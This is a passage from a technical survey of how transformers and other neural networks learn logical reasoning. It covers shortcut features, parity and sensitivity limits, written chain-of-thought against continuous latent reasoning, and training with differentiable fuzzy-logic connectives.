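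The number of problems we have to generate grows quickly as we remove more features. The answer is "true" for 90.8% of rule-first problems with 15 facts. This rises to 97.5% if the average length of the facts and rules also falls in a certain narrow range, and to 99.1% if there are also exactly 58 rules. At 97.5%, 1,000 problems include only 25 with the answer "false". Matching each of these with one "true" problem leaves 50, so we have to generate 20 times as many problems as we keep. At 99.1%, the factor is about 56. Balancing the number of rules alone, and only up to 80, had already required 5.6 million problems to obtain 560,000.

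This argument concerns the difficulty of building a good training set and does not prove that none can exist. No dataset could remove every feature that predicts the answer, because the result of forward chaining is such a feature. Unlike the others, it predicts the answer perfectly however we sample the problems.

### Newer networks on the same test

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, repeated the test with a decoder-only transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. On both rule-first and label-first problems, the transformer did much worse when trained on answers alone than when trained with written steps.

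Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, tried harder to remove the shortcuts. They added pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers, which reduced the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.28 to 0.02. They trained on rule-first problems, let every word of a problem attend to every other word, and used written steps as a second training target, although the network still answered directly in the test. The table gives the accuracy at depth 6.

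| Layers | Tested on rule-first | Tested on label-first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66% | 53% |
| 4 | 81% | 57% |
| 8 | 95% | 62% |

Eight layers are enough for six steps in Zhang and colleagues' construction. But the trained eight-layer network scored only 62% on label-first problems, not much better than BERT had four years earlier. Wider layers hardly helped. With 128 layers, direct answers became about as accurate as answers with written steps, but only on problems up to depth 6, the maximum in training. Vompa and Tammet cannot fully explain why the network needed so many layers.

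They also measured how much each change affected the accuracy of eight-layer networks' direct answers on label-first problems. Adding written steps to the training raised accuracy by about 19 percentage points on average. The paired problems added about 7 points if the training included written steps, but made no measurable difference if it didn't. Vompa and Tammet suggest that some networks rely entirely on shortcuts to reduce their loss, so removing the shortcuts leaves them nothing to learn from.

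### Parity and vanishing margins

Parity is a simpler test, with no text to read and no rules to look up. The task is to determine whether an odd number of the input bits are 1. Flipping any one bit flips the answer.

No transformer with hard attention can compute parity for inputs of every length. Michael Hahn proves this in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) by fixing a few input bits so that attention is limited to a small number of positions. The output then depends on only a few of the remaining bits. Flipping any other remaining bit changes the parity but not the output, so the network is wrong on one of the two inputs.

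For softmax, the difficulty is the small margin between answers. By Hahn's lemma, changing one of n bits changes the output by at most C/n, for some constant C. Two strings that differ in one bit have opposite parities, so their outputs must lie on opposite sides of the decision threshold, and at least one must be within C/(2n) of it. All the answers may still be correct, but for long strings the network's confidence is barely above chance.

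Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, nevertheless constructed a transformer that computes parity with perfect accuracy. They used layer normalisation, which rescales vectors to a standard size, to make its answers as confident as they liked. The rescaling can magnify small differences enormously, whereas Hahn's lemma assumes that magnification is limited.

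### Why the parity solution is fragile

Training did not produce the solution that Chiang and Cholak constructed. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain this through average sensitivity, the average number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped.

| Function of 100 bits | Average sensitivity | Transformers trained on answers |
|---|---|---|
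| The first bit | 1 | Learn it well, but can fail on longer strings |
| Parity of three particular bits | 3 | Learn it well |
| Are most bits 1? | About 8 | Learn it and stay accurate on longer strings |
| Parity of all the bits | 100 | Struggle to learn it and fail on longer strings |

The first-bit function shows that the dispersion problem, like sensitivity, can cause difficulty. To compute this function, the network has to keep its attention on one position. Chiang and Cholak found a simple remedy for this problem.

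Hahn and Rofin proved that for a transformer to compute parity, either its weights or the magnification by layer normalisation must grow with input length. Strong magnification also amplifies the effects of small errors in the weights. Even a tiny random change to the weights of a transformer that computes parity will, on average, change its outputs substantially once the inputs are long enough. Gradient descent therefore has to reach the right weights almost exactly, and any remaining error causes failure on sufficiently long strings.

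The theorem describes very long inputs, not how training proceeds, but Hahn and Rofin's experiments are consistent with it. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. For parity, the effect of small weight changes grew steadily with length, while for the other functions it was far smaller and hardly grew. Some networks did learn parity at a fixed length. On 25-bit strings, the loss fell suddenly just as the network became much more sensitive to changes in its weights.

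The bias toward low sensitivity also affects how transformers fill in a truth table. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on random functions of ten bits, giving them the outputs for 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs. The transformers completed the tables with functions less sensitive than the originals.

### When the relevant bits are hidden

The problem is hard for a different reason if only some bits count and the network must discover which. Suppose the answer is the parity of 30 bits out of 60, and a network has found 29 of them. The missing bit is 0 as often as it is 1, so the parity of the 29 bits matches the correct answer exactly half the time, which is no better than if the network had found none.

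The gradient has the same defect. Write each bit as 1 or −1, so that the parity y is the product of the relevant bits. If f(x) is the network's output, the slope of the average squared error with respect to a weight w is

2 · average of (f(x) − y) · g(x)

where g(x) is the slope of f(x) with respect to w. Only the average of y · g(x) depends on which bits are relevant. The parities of two different sets of bits are uncorrelated. If we compute this average for every possible set and add up the squares, the total is therefore at most the average of g(x)². With N possible sets, the typical size of the informative part is at most 1/√N times the typical size of g.

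There are about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose 30 bits from 60, so this fraction is about 3 × 10⁻⁹. That is smaller than both the relative rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic, about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and the error from estimating the average with a million random examples, about 10⁻³. If only three of the 60 bits count, N is 34,220 and the fraction is about 0.005, which is much easier to detect. This fits the finding that transformers learn the parity of a few bits well.

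*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) extends an earlier theorem of this kind to finite training sets. If the number of relevant bits grows in proportion to the total, and the gradients contain exponentially small errors chosen to be as harmful as possible, a method that uses only polynomially many gradients almost certainly fails to learn the parity. If the loss also covers the intermediate parities, one gradient step is enough.

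Each example gives a linear equation, in arithmetic modulo 2, about which bits count, so enough examples together contain the information needed to find them. For d input bits, Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, finds them from a number of examples proportional to d in about d³ steps. It succeeds because it combines individual examples, while the theorem covers only methods that use gradients averaged over the data. Kim and Suzuki also point out that some networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time, can learn parity in polynomial time.

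### "And" and "or" over hidden bits

*Minimalist Softmax Attention Provably Learns Constrained Boolean Functions* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a single attention head that has to find which input bits an "and" or an "or" depends on. One gradient step was enough to find them when the training targets included the results for pairs of those bits. The paper also proves that learning from final answers alone fails, even with a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of bits.

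The theorem is about whether the learner identifies the relevant bits, not whether it predicts the answer, so it doesn't show that attention can't learn "and". With random inputs, the "and" of 30 bits is true about once in a billion examples, so a network that always answers "false" is almost never wrong. Until a true example appears, the answers give any learner almost no information about which bits are relevant. Hu and colleagues think it unlikely that the proof for parity would carry over to "and" and "or", because their answers are so unbalanced.

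Better examples make the task easy. If we set every bit to 1 except one, the "and" is false exactly when that bit is relevant, so 60 such examples, one for each bit, identify all the relevant bits.

### Continuity, training data and objective

The training data and objective explain much more of the failure on SimpleLogic than continuity does. The hand-built BERT is as continuous as the trained one, yet it solves every problem. Continuity alone can't explain the failures on parity either. Recurrent networks are also continuous and trained by gradient descent, but they learn parity easily and stay correct on longer strings. A recurrent network can update one stored bit at each symbol, whereas a transformer has to combine all positions in a fixed number of layers.

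György and colleagues show that data can be inadequate even if they cover the whole problem space. For example, the rules "the first number is greater than the second" and "the first number is at least as great as the second" disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens for about one in a billion random pairs of 30-bit numbers. Until the training data include such a pair, no learner, whether it uses real numbers or crisp logic, can tell which rule produced the answers.

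Carefully chosen data can remove this obstacle. Both rules are linear, meaning that a single step neuron can compute either one. György and colleagues prove that every linear rule on d bits has a set of at most 2d + 2 examples from which a margin-maximising learner recovers it exactly. For two 30-bit numbers, d is 60, so 122 examples are enough. In their simulations, however, gradient descent was very slow to reach the exact rule even with a good set of examples.

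The training objective can also make a correct network worse. Guy Van den Broeck, one of the SimpleLogic authors, showed this in 2023 by taking a transformer whose weights solved a logical reasoning problem exactly and training it further on instances of that problem. György and colleagues report that this training can destroy the exact solution. They attribute this to the usual loss, cross-entropy, which penalises any probability below 1 for the correct answer. Softmax never gives a probability of exactly 1, so the loss still has a slope when every answer is right. Gradient descent therefore keeps changing the weights to raise the average confidence on the training data, even if this makes rare cases wrong.

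Continuity therefore contributes indirectly. A loss that counted only wrong answers would not push the network away from an exact solution, but it would have zero slope, like the step function, so gradient descent couldn't find that solution.

Training on final answers alone can still work if the network is allowed to write steps and the data are suitable. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) finds that transformers rewarded only for the final answer learn to work step by step if the training data include enough simple problems. In one experiment, a transformer trained on problems that needed at most four steps also learned to solve problems that needed up to eleven.

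## Experiments with intermediate steps: written tokens against continuous states

Networks trained only on answers often relied on shortcuts or learned nothing. Most current language models can write intermediate steps in tokens, called a chain of thought, before answering. Each written token replaces a continuous result with one definite symbol. This removes small errors but also loses information, so some researchers have trained networks to pass on the continuous result instead.

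### What writing a token does

The last layer of a transformer produces a list of numbers called the hidden state. The network uses it to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The program that runs the network then picks one token, either the highest-scoring one or one drawn at random with the softmax probabilities, and adds it to the text. Later steps depend only on the text, so any detail of the hidden state that didn't affect the choice is lost.

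Suppose the scores are 5 for "true" and 1 for "false", and the program picks the higher one. If numerical errors change the scores to 4.2 and 1.9, the network still writes "true", so the next step starts from the same token as it would without the errors. If larger errors change them to 2.9 and 3, the network writes "false", and the text doesn't show how close the scores were.

The margin between the top score and the others determines how much error the scores can contain before the choice of token changes. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, point out that if the top token has probability p, its score exceeds every other score by at least ln(p/(1 − p)). This minimum margin is about 4.6 for p = 0.99, but only 0.4 for p = 0.6.

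A longer chain of written tokens is more likely to contain a mistake. If each of fifty steps is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the answer, the answer is right with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. To raise that to 99%, each step would have to be right 99.98% of the time. If the steps stay at 99% but a check finds and corrects nine out of ten mistakes, the answer is right about 95% of the time.

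The result also depends on how the program picks tokens. If the network gives the right token a probability of 0.99 at every step, sampling from its probabilities gives the 60% just calculated, while always taking the most probable token gives no mistakes.

### What transformers can compute with written steps

The number of layers in a transformer limits how many operations it can do in sequence in a single pass. Each new token goes through all the layers again, so a longer chain of thought allows a longer computation. Earlier proofs that transformers can simulate Turing machines relied on this, but they typically assumed hard attention or numbers whose precision grows with the length of the text.

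Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, proved a version for softmax attention and rounded numbers. Their network's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the length of the longest computation it has to handle. For each step of the machine, the network writes one token that records the new state, the symbol written and the movement along the tape. At regular intervals it also writes the current tape position in binary. To read the current cell, the network searches for the latest token that records a write to that cell.

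Brösamle and Eckstein's construction starts from a hard-attention network in which every stored value is −1, 0 or 1. This keeps the attention scores well separated, so moderately larger weights can make softmax attention behave almost like hard attention. After each attention step, extra ReLUs round any value within 1/4 of −1, 0 or 1 to that number. The network therefore discretises its values within layers as well as between tokens. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that the common 16-bit format bfloat16 is precise enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens, whereas rounding can break some earlier constructions on short texts even with 32 bits.

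They also analyse summarised chains of thought, in which the network occasionally writes a summary of the machine's current state and continues from the summary alone. The text the network reads at any one time then needs to be only about as long as the memory the computation uses, however long the computation runs.

To see whether the theory predicts what networks learn, Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to imitate a Sudoku solver that fills in cells and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. With summaries, six layers were enough. Without them, a network of the same size trained on puzzles that needed up to 16,384 tokens did poorly at lengths well short of that limit. Adding two layers solved the problem, but using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers made almost no difference. These results fit their theorem, which requires a larger network at long lengths, better than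 earlier theorems that require more precision.

A twelve-layer network with summaries was trained only on Sudoku puzzles that needed at most 4,096 tokens. It solved 99.96% of 10,000 test puzzles and 92 of the 100 hardest, which took between one and nine million tokens each. If a fatal mistake was equally likely at every token, it happened less than once in ten million tokens. The network could generalise so far because harder Sudokus need a longer search but no more memory, so with summaries it never had to attend to a longer text than in training.

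### Training networks to take steps

Brösamle and Eckstein's theorem doesn't show that training finds suitable weights. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent finds such weights in a simple case, a one-layer transformer without position embeddings. Each problem is a chain of assignments such as "b = −a, c = −b, a = 1", and the network writes the variables' values one after another. At each step, attention has to find the last value written and the assignment that uses it.

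How far the solution generalises depends on the operations in the assignments:

- With rotations of a dial, exactly one operation leads from any position to any other. Training on short problems then gives a network that solves problems up to length dᶜ, where d is the maximum length in the setting and c is a constant between 0 and 1.
- With permutations of five objects, 24 different operations move the first object to the second place. The network then generalises only to a constant multiple of the training length, because irrelevant assignments take some of the attention weight.

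Self-training can overcome the second limit. In each round, the network writes solutions to problems twice as long as before and trains on them, so it reaches length d after a number of rounds proportional to log d. No transformer of fixed depth can track permutations of five objects in one pass at every length, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

Room for intermediate steps is not enough if training doesn't teach them. Kim and Suzuki tested this on the parity of 32 hidden bits out of 64, a task that gives gradient descent almost no signal from answers alone. They arranged the task as a tree that combines bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on. A one-layer transformer applied itself repeatedly to fill in the tree, and it trained on 100,000 strings in four ways:

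- With a loss on the final answer only, its output stayed near 0, halfway between the two possible answers, −1 and 1.
- With a loss on every result in the tree, it improved on the intermediate results, but early mistakes spoiled later steps and the final answer never improved.
- With teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier results at each step during training, it solved the task.
- With a filter that blanked out later steps until the earlier ones worked, it also solved the task, one level of the tree at a time.

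The steps in this experiment are real numbers rather than tokens. To combine two results a and b, the network applies a fixed function to their average. The function must return −1 at 0, return 1 at −1 and 1, and be flat at all three points. One such function is −cos(πt). If the inputs are 0.9 and −1 instead of 1 and −1, it returns about −0.988, so an error of 0.1 shrinks to 0.012. Supervising the steps therefore made parity learnable without written symbols, because the flat function removed the errors that tokens would otherwise remove. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent with chain of thought and teacher forcing also solves parity.

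### Imitating a satisfiability solver

Many logic problems require search as well as deduction. Solving a satisfiability problem means determining whether some assignment of truth values meets every condition in a list, such as "x or not y or z". A standard solver assumes a value for one variable, deduces what follows, and backtracks if a condition fails. Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, had transformers write out this process token by token. The solver can withdraw a wrong guess because the text records it as an assumption, but it has no such way to correct a wrong deduction.

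Pan and colleagues first compiled a program into a seven-layer transformer, without training. At each step, the transformer checks all the conditions at once, and it solved every test problem with 4 to 20 variables. The proved limit on its chain of thought is about 42 million tokens for 20 variables, but no test problem of that size took more than about 485.

They then trained transformers on 500,000 problems at a time, each with a solver's written steps. To rule out shortcuts, they kept the ratio of conditions to variables near the point where satisfiable and unsatisfiable problems are about equally common. One of their three sampling methods produced pairs of problems that differed in a single token but had opposite answers.

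On problems with as many variables as in training, over 99% of answers were right, even when the test problems came from a different sampling method. BERT, which answered SimpleLogic problems without writing steps, had failed this kind of transfer. The written steps were less reliable than the answers: every token was correct in 86% to 99% of cases. In the worst case, 99.8% of answers were correct but only 86.1% of full solutions were, so on nearly 14% of problems the network broke the solver's rules and still gave the right answer.

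Accuracy fell sharply on problems with more variables than in training. Pan and colleagues relate this to their construction. Its size depends on the number of variables, and its softmax errors limit the problems that fixed weights can handle. But their compiled network handles 4 to 20 variables with one set of weights, so failures within that range come from training rather than from a limit on what transformers can represent.

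### Feeding the hidden state back

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". For a set number of steps, the network receives its own last hidden state as the next input instead of writing a token. Nobody knows what the right hidden states would be, so training begins with written solutions. Training then replaces the first written step with one or two continuous states, then the second, and so on until no written steps remain.

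Hao and colleagues tested GPT-2 on school mathematics (GSM8k) and two sets of logic problems. In ProsQA, the harder logic set, the model must use rules such as "every dax is a wug" to decide which of two categories someone belongs to. Many chains of rules do not lead to the answer.

| Training and reasoning method | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
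| Answers only | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Coconut without gradual replacement | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |
| Gradual replacement by pause tokens | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |

The usual explanation for the high ProsQA score is that a continuous state can hold several branches of a search at once. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, worked this out for a two-layer transformer. Each concept has its own vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others, and a state is the sum of the vectors for every concept reached so far, rescaled to length 1. Suppose Rex is a dax, every dax is a wug and a zug, and every wug is a blicket. The states then contain:

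1. Rex and dax, each with weight 0.71
2. Rex, dax, wug and zug, each with weight 0.5
3. Rex, dax, wug, zug and blicket, each with weight 0.45

At every step, attention selects all the rules that start from a concept in the sum and adds the concepts they lead to. A threshold then removes tiny weights and makes the rest equal, so the state is continuous but represents a crisp set, in which each concept is either present or absent. To classify Rex as a blicket or a gorple, the network compares the final state with the vectors for both concepts. The match is 0.45 for "blicket" and 0 for "gorple".

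This network needs only as many steps as the longest path in the graph of rules. For written tokens and a fixed number of layers, the best known result uses a number of steps proportional to n², where n is the number of concepts, but nobody has proved that fewer steps would not be enough. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, a two-layer transformer trained from scratch with continuous states was almost perfect on ProsQA problems of three or four steps. With written steps, two layers scored about 75% and twelve layers 83%, while guessing scores 50%. The continuous states matched reachable concepts much more closely than unreachable ones.

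The network followed several branches without being trained to do so. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) explains this with a simplified model in which the attention score for matching rules stays bounded during training. Attention therefore never concentrates on a single rule. This softness makes attention unreliable for looking up one fact, but it helps the network follow several branches.

### Do the continuous states do the work?

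The last row of the table casts doubt on this explanation for GPT-2. Pause tokens carry no information from one step to the next, yet the model trained with them on the same gradual schedule scored 96.6% on ProsQA, almost as high as with Coconut. Most of the gain on ProsQA must therefore come from the training schedule. On GSM8k, Coconut beat pause tokens by ten percentage points, so the continuous states seem to help with arithmetic.

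Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, removed the continuous states from trained networks. Accuracy fell by at most one point in GPT-2 and three other pretrained models fine-tuned on ProsQA. The final answer was already the leading candidate before the first continuous state, which suggests that these networks found it in a single pass and then copied it through the continuous states.

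In two-layer networks trained from scratch, by contrast, accuracy was 94.5% with the continuous states and 13.8% without them, and the states did represent several possible next steps. Wider vectors helped much more than extra layers, as one would expect if each state has to represent many concepts separately. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that pretraining on ordinary text, which rewards a definite prediction of the next token, teaches networks to commit to one option.

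A pattern in the hidden states is weak evidence of how a network reasons. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) proposes a control that keeps the training schedule and the number of steps but replaces each fed-back state with a learned vector that is the same for every problem. If a pattern also appears in this control, it can't be evidence that feeding the state back matters.

### Drift

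Continuous states pass on their errors as well as their information. Suppose each step multiplies an existing error by at most L and adds random noise with an average square of s. By Zou and colleagues' formula, the average squared error after M steps is then at most

s · (1 + L² + L⁴ + … + L^(2M−2))

For six steps, this is 6s if L = 1 and about 103s if L = 1.5. If L = 0.5, it never exceeds 1.34s, however many steps there are. Drift is therefore not inevitable, but a step that shrinks every difference also gradually erases the information it should carry. The solution is to shrink differences only around certain stable values and keep those values apart, as steep neurons do. The threshold in Zhu and colleagues' network has the same purpose.

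Zou and colleagues added random noise to GPT-2 networks to compare the two forms. With written steps, accuracy stayed constant until the noise reached a certain size and then dropped sharply. With six continuous states, accuracy on GSM8k declined steadily from the smallest amounts of noise. Accuracy on ProsQA hardly fell, which Zou and colleagues attribute to a greater tolerance for error in search problems. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' result suggests a simpler explanation, that fine-tuned networks barely use their continuous states on ProsQA.

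### Matching the form to the task

Continuous states suit problems like ProsQA because every rule has a single condition and conclusions from different branches never conflict, so the network can put everything it has reached into one sum. In satisfiability problems, the branches rest on incompatible assumptions. If x and y are both true in one branch and both false in the other, the sum contains x, y, "not x" and "not y". The sum is the same if one branch has x true and y false and the other has x false and y true, so which assumptions belong together can't be recovered from the sum. Separate vectors for every complete assignment would avoid this, but p variables have 2ᵖ assignments. A written search doesn't need them because it explores one branch at a time.

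The ProsQA comparison also puts written steps at a disadvantage. The written solutions in the training data contain only the correct path, so the network had no examples of backtracking from a dead end. Pan and colleagues' transformers learned to backtrack in writing because their training data included such examples.

Written steps do better where an intermediate result has to be exact. In arithmetic, a small shift in a continuous state can turn 41 into 42, and every later step uses the wrong number. This fits the GSM8k scores, although Coconut used only about 8 tokens or states per problem, compared with 25 for written steps. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) suggests that shorter reasoning doesn't require continuous states, since chains of abstract tokens can shorten it by a similar amount.

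In a proof, one step may also have to combine several earlier conclusions. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), networks trained only on answers learned to form continuous states for parity and for finding paths in graphs. Their attention concentrated on the latest state, which summarised everything the next step needed. It is still unclear whether one state could summarise enough of a long proof, or whether the network would have to look up earlier conclusions individually, as it can in a written text.

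## Experiments with soft logical connectives in training

In the experiments so far, networks learned the rules of logic from examples. If we already know a rule about the subject, we can write it with continuous connectives and add a term to the loss that measures how far the rule falls short of full truth. Gradient descent then adjusts the network to make the rule truer. Computing this term requires no labels, so researchers use the method mainly when labelled data are scarce.

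### One rule as a loss

Suppose a network reads a person's medical records and outputs degrees of truth of 0.9 for "smokes" and 0.3 for "coughs". With the Łukasiewicz conditional, the rule "if smokes, then coughs" has degree 1 − 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.4, so the loss is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Raising "coughs" and lowering "smokes" reduce the loss equally fast, so gradient descent does both. The two outputs meet at 0.6, where the rule is fully true and the slope of the loss becomes zero.

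Researchers also use conditionals that define "if a then c" as "not a, or c", and these give different results from the three standard ones. In the table, we assume that we can move the two outputs directly in small steps, whereas a real network has to change shared weights.

| Conditional | Degree at the start | Slope for "coughs" | Slope for "smokes" | Final "smokes", "coughs" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
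| Gödel | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 0.90, 0.90 |
| Product | 0.33 | 1.11 | −0.37 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.40 | 1 | −1 | 0.60, 0.60 |
| max(1 − a, c) | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 0.90, 1 |
| 1 − a + ac | 0.37 | 0.90 | −0.70 | 0.57, 1 |

All five agree on crisp inputs, but they draw different conclusions about this patient.

A network can also satisfy a rule for the wrong reason. If it gives everyone degree 0 for "smokes", it completely satisfies the rule that smokers cough without learning anything about coughing. *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (2024) is about avoiding such solutions. Lowering the degree of the condition is often the right correction, though. In *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen give the example of a network that breaks the rule "all ravens are black" by reporting a raven that isn't black. Most things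 that aren't black aren't ravens, so the network is more likely to be wrong about "raven" than about "black".

### Rules about many objects

"Everyone who smokes coughs" is a long "and" with one input per person, and the three families train it very differently:

- With min, only the lowest input has a nonzero slope, so each step corrects one person. If someone has thrown red paint over a raven, min singles out that raven and pushes the network to misdescribe it.
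- With the Łukasiewicz "and", n inputs have nonzero slopes only if their average is above (n − 1)/n. This holds for 1/n! of all possible inputs, or about one in 3.6 million for n = 10.
- With the product, the slope for one input is the product of the others. For ten inputs of 0.5 it is 0.5⁹, about 0.002.

The remedy for the product is to take its logarithm, which is a sum of logarithms. The slope for an input x is then 1/x, whatever the other inputs are, so the lowest inputs get the strongest correction. Maximizing this sum is the same as minimizing the usual cross-entropy loss with "true" as the label for every input.

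### Why no "and" has every wanted property

Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, showed that some of these defects are unavoidable. They wanted scores that would help robots learn tasks with several conditions, and considered three properties of "and":

- "x and x" equals x.
- Grouping makes no difference.
- If all the inputs are equal, raising any one of them raises the result, at a nonzero rate. They call this shadow-lifting.

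No "and" has all three properties. Suppose the inputs are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.81, and we raise the second to 0.81. The first two properties let us merge equal inputs, so the lists before and after the change both reduce to 0.8 and 0.81 and have the same value. The same happens if we replace 0.81 throughout with a number closer to 0.8, which contradicts shadow-lifting. Min lacks shadow-lifting, and the product lacks the first property.

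They also proved that no smooth "and" can satisfy "x and x equals x" if positive scores mean true and negative scores mean false. When one score is 0 and the other is positive, the result must be 0, because it changes sign there. Raising either score alone from (0, 0) therefore leaves the result at 0, so the slope in each score is zero at that point. For a smooth function, raising both scores by a tiny amount ε then changes the result by much less than ε, but "x and x equals x" requires a change of exactly ε.

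Of the logics compared in *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (2023), only Gödel's kept all the logical laws considered, but it had neither smoothness nor shadow-lifting. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) checked such properties with the proof assistant Rocq and corrected errors in earlier work.

### Comparing connectives on handwritten digits

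Van Krieken and colleagues trained a classifier on images of handwritten digits, with labels for only 1% of them. One rule was that two images of a zero show the same digit. Without rules, accuracy was 95.2%. Product connectives, with a logarithm used to interpret "for every", raised it to 96.5%. Gödel connectives gave 95.3% and Łukasiewicz connectives 94.9%.

In the product network, only 8% of the rules' gradient raised conclusions, and 72% of that went in the right direction. The other 92% lowered conditions and was right 99% of the time. Removing the gradient that lowers conditions doesn't help. The standard Gödel conditional never lowers a condition, and in a separate test it reduced accuracy to 90.5%.

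Mixing families of connectives worked best. On rules about digits that sum to nine, a network that used Łukasiewicz connectives throughout learned nothing, because their gradients were zero for the whole run. Accuracy reached 97.0% when Łukasiewicz connectives were used only in the short "and" and "or" formulas, with the logarithmic product for "for every" and an average for "for some". Replacing them in those formulas with product or min connectives gave only about 20%. A mixed network with both sets of rules achieved the best result, 98.0%, but such mixtures break the usual logical laws. Ladder Networks, a method without logical rules, had already reached 98.9% with 100 labelled images.

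*Time to Reason* (2026) found that the product also outperformed the other two families on rules about time, such as "at every step, this condition holds". With min, only one step in the sequence receives a gradient, so training depends heavily on which step that is.

### Logic Tensor Networks

Logic Tensor Networks represent each object as a list of numbers and each predicate, such as "smokes", as a network that turns the list into a degree of truth. Training adjusts both to make the known facts and rules as true as possible. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) gives the current formulas for quantifiers over n cases with degrees u₁ to uₙ:

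- For every: 1 − (average of (1 − uᵢ)ᵖ)^(1/p)
- For some: (average of uᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

Every case receives some gradient unless its degree is already at an extreme, but the results aren't classical even for crisp inputs. With p = 2, if 99 people obey a rule completely and one breaks it completely, "everyone obeys the rule" has degree 0.9, although it is false. If exactly one person in 100 smokes, "someone smokes" has degree 0.1, although it is true. A larger p brings both values closer to the classical ones but concentrates the gradient on a few cases, as min does.

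Bianchi and Hitzler (2019), in *On the Capabilities of Logic Tensor Networks for Deductive Reasoning*, tested whether a network that satisfies its facts and rules to a high degree also makes correct deductions. They gave a network the direct links in a tree of 25 categories, such as "cats are felines", and the rule that a subclass of a subclass is a subclass. The best network satisfied these facts and rules to degree 0.99, but it predicted only 55 true subclass relations, missed 26 and predicted 36 false ones. For example, it correctly classified cats as animals but also classified them as birds. Its accuracy was 89%, against 85% for always answering "no".

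This network computed "for every" as a plain average. The subclass rule applies to 25³ = 15,625 triples of categories, so the average can be 0.99 even when about 156 triples violate the rule completely.

A second test, on family trees, showed that the wording of the rules matters. Adding two rules about ancestors raised precision on the multi-step cases by 0.19, although one of the two already followed from the original rules and so would change nothing in classical logic.

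### Logical Neural Networks

Riegel, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Logical Neural Networks*, build the formulas into the network itself. Each connective in each formula has its own neuron, and so does each basic claim. Most of their examples use weighted Łukasiewicz connectives, such as

x₁ or … or xₙ = clip(1 − β + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)

where β is a bias and the weights show how much each input counts. With β and all weights equal to 1, this is the ordinary Łukasiewicz "or".

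Each neuron stores a lower and an upper bound on its degree of truth instead of a single value. The bounds start at 0 and 1 for anything unknown. An upward pass computes bounds for formulas from their parts, and a downward pass computes bounds for the parts from the formulas. For the smoking rule, the downward pass uses

- lower bound of "coughs" = max(0, lower bound of rule + lower bound of "smokes" − 1)
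- upper bound of "smokes" = min(1, 1 − lower bound of rule + upper bound of "coughs")

The first formula reasons from the condition to the conclusion, and the second from a false conclusion back to a false condition. If the rule is fully true, the results are:

| Given | Bounds for "smokes" | Bounds for "coughs" | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Unknown |
| Smokes | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | Both true |
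| Doesn't cough | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0 | Both false |
| Smokes and doesn't cough | Lower 1, upper 0 | Lower 1, upper 0 | Contradiction |

A single degree of 0.5 could not distinguish the first row from the last. The passes only tighten the bounds, so the bounds can't oscillate. Riegel and colleagues prove that the bounds come within any chosen distance of their final values in finite time.

To recover classical behaviour, they choose a threshold α above 1/2 and count degrees of at least α as true and degrees of at most 1 − α as false. An "or" neuron must return at least α whenever one input is at least α, even if the others are 0. It must also return at most 1 − α when all its inputs are at most 1 − α. The ordinary Łukasiewicz "or" fails the second condition at α = 0.9, because two false inputs of 0.1 give 0.2. Weights of 1.2 and a β of 1.15 satisfy both conditions, with outputs of 0.93 and 0.09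 in the hardest cases. Together, the conditions can be met for n inputs only if α is above n/(n + 1), so with ten inputs α must be above about 0.91.

These conditions also prevent training from reducing any weight to zero, so the network cannot learn to ignore an input. Riegel and colleagues therefore propose another activation function, made of three straight segments whose corners move with the weights. It gives classical results for classical inputs without restricting the weights.

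On a standard test with 102,707 facts about a university, the network found every correct answer to 14 queries and no wrong ones. It also proved all 25 common-sense problems it was given from a library for theorem provers. Riegel and colleagues had narrowed these down from 937 by removing problems with functions or equality, which the network couldn't handle.

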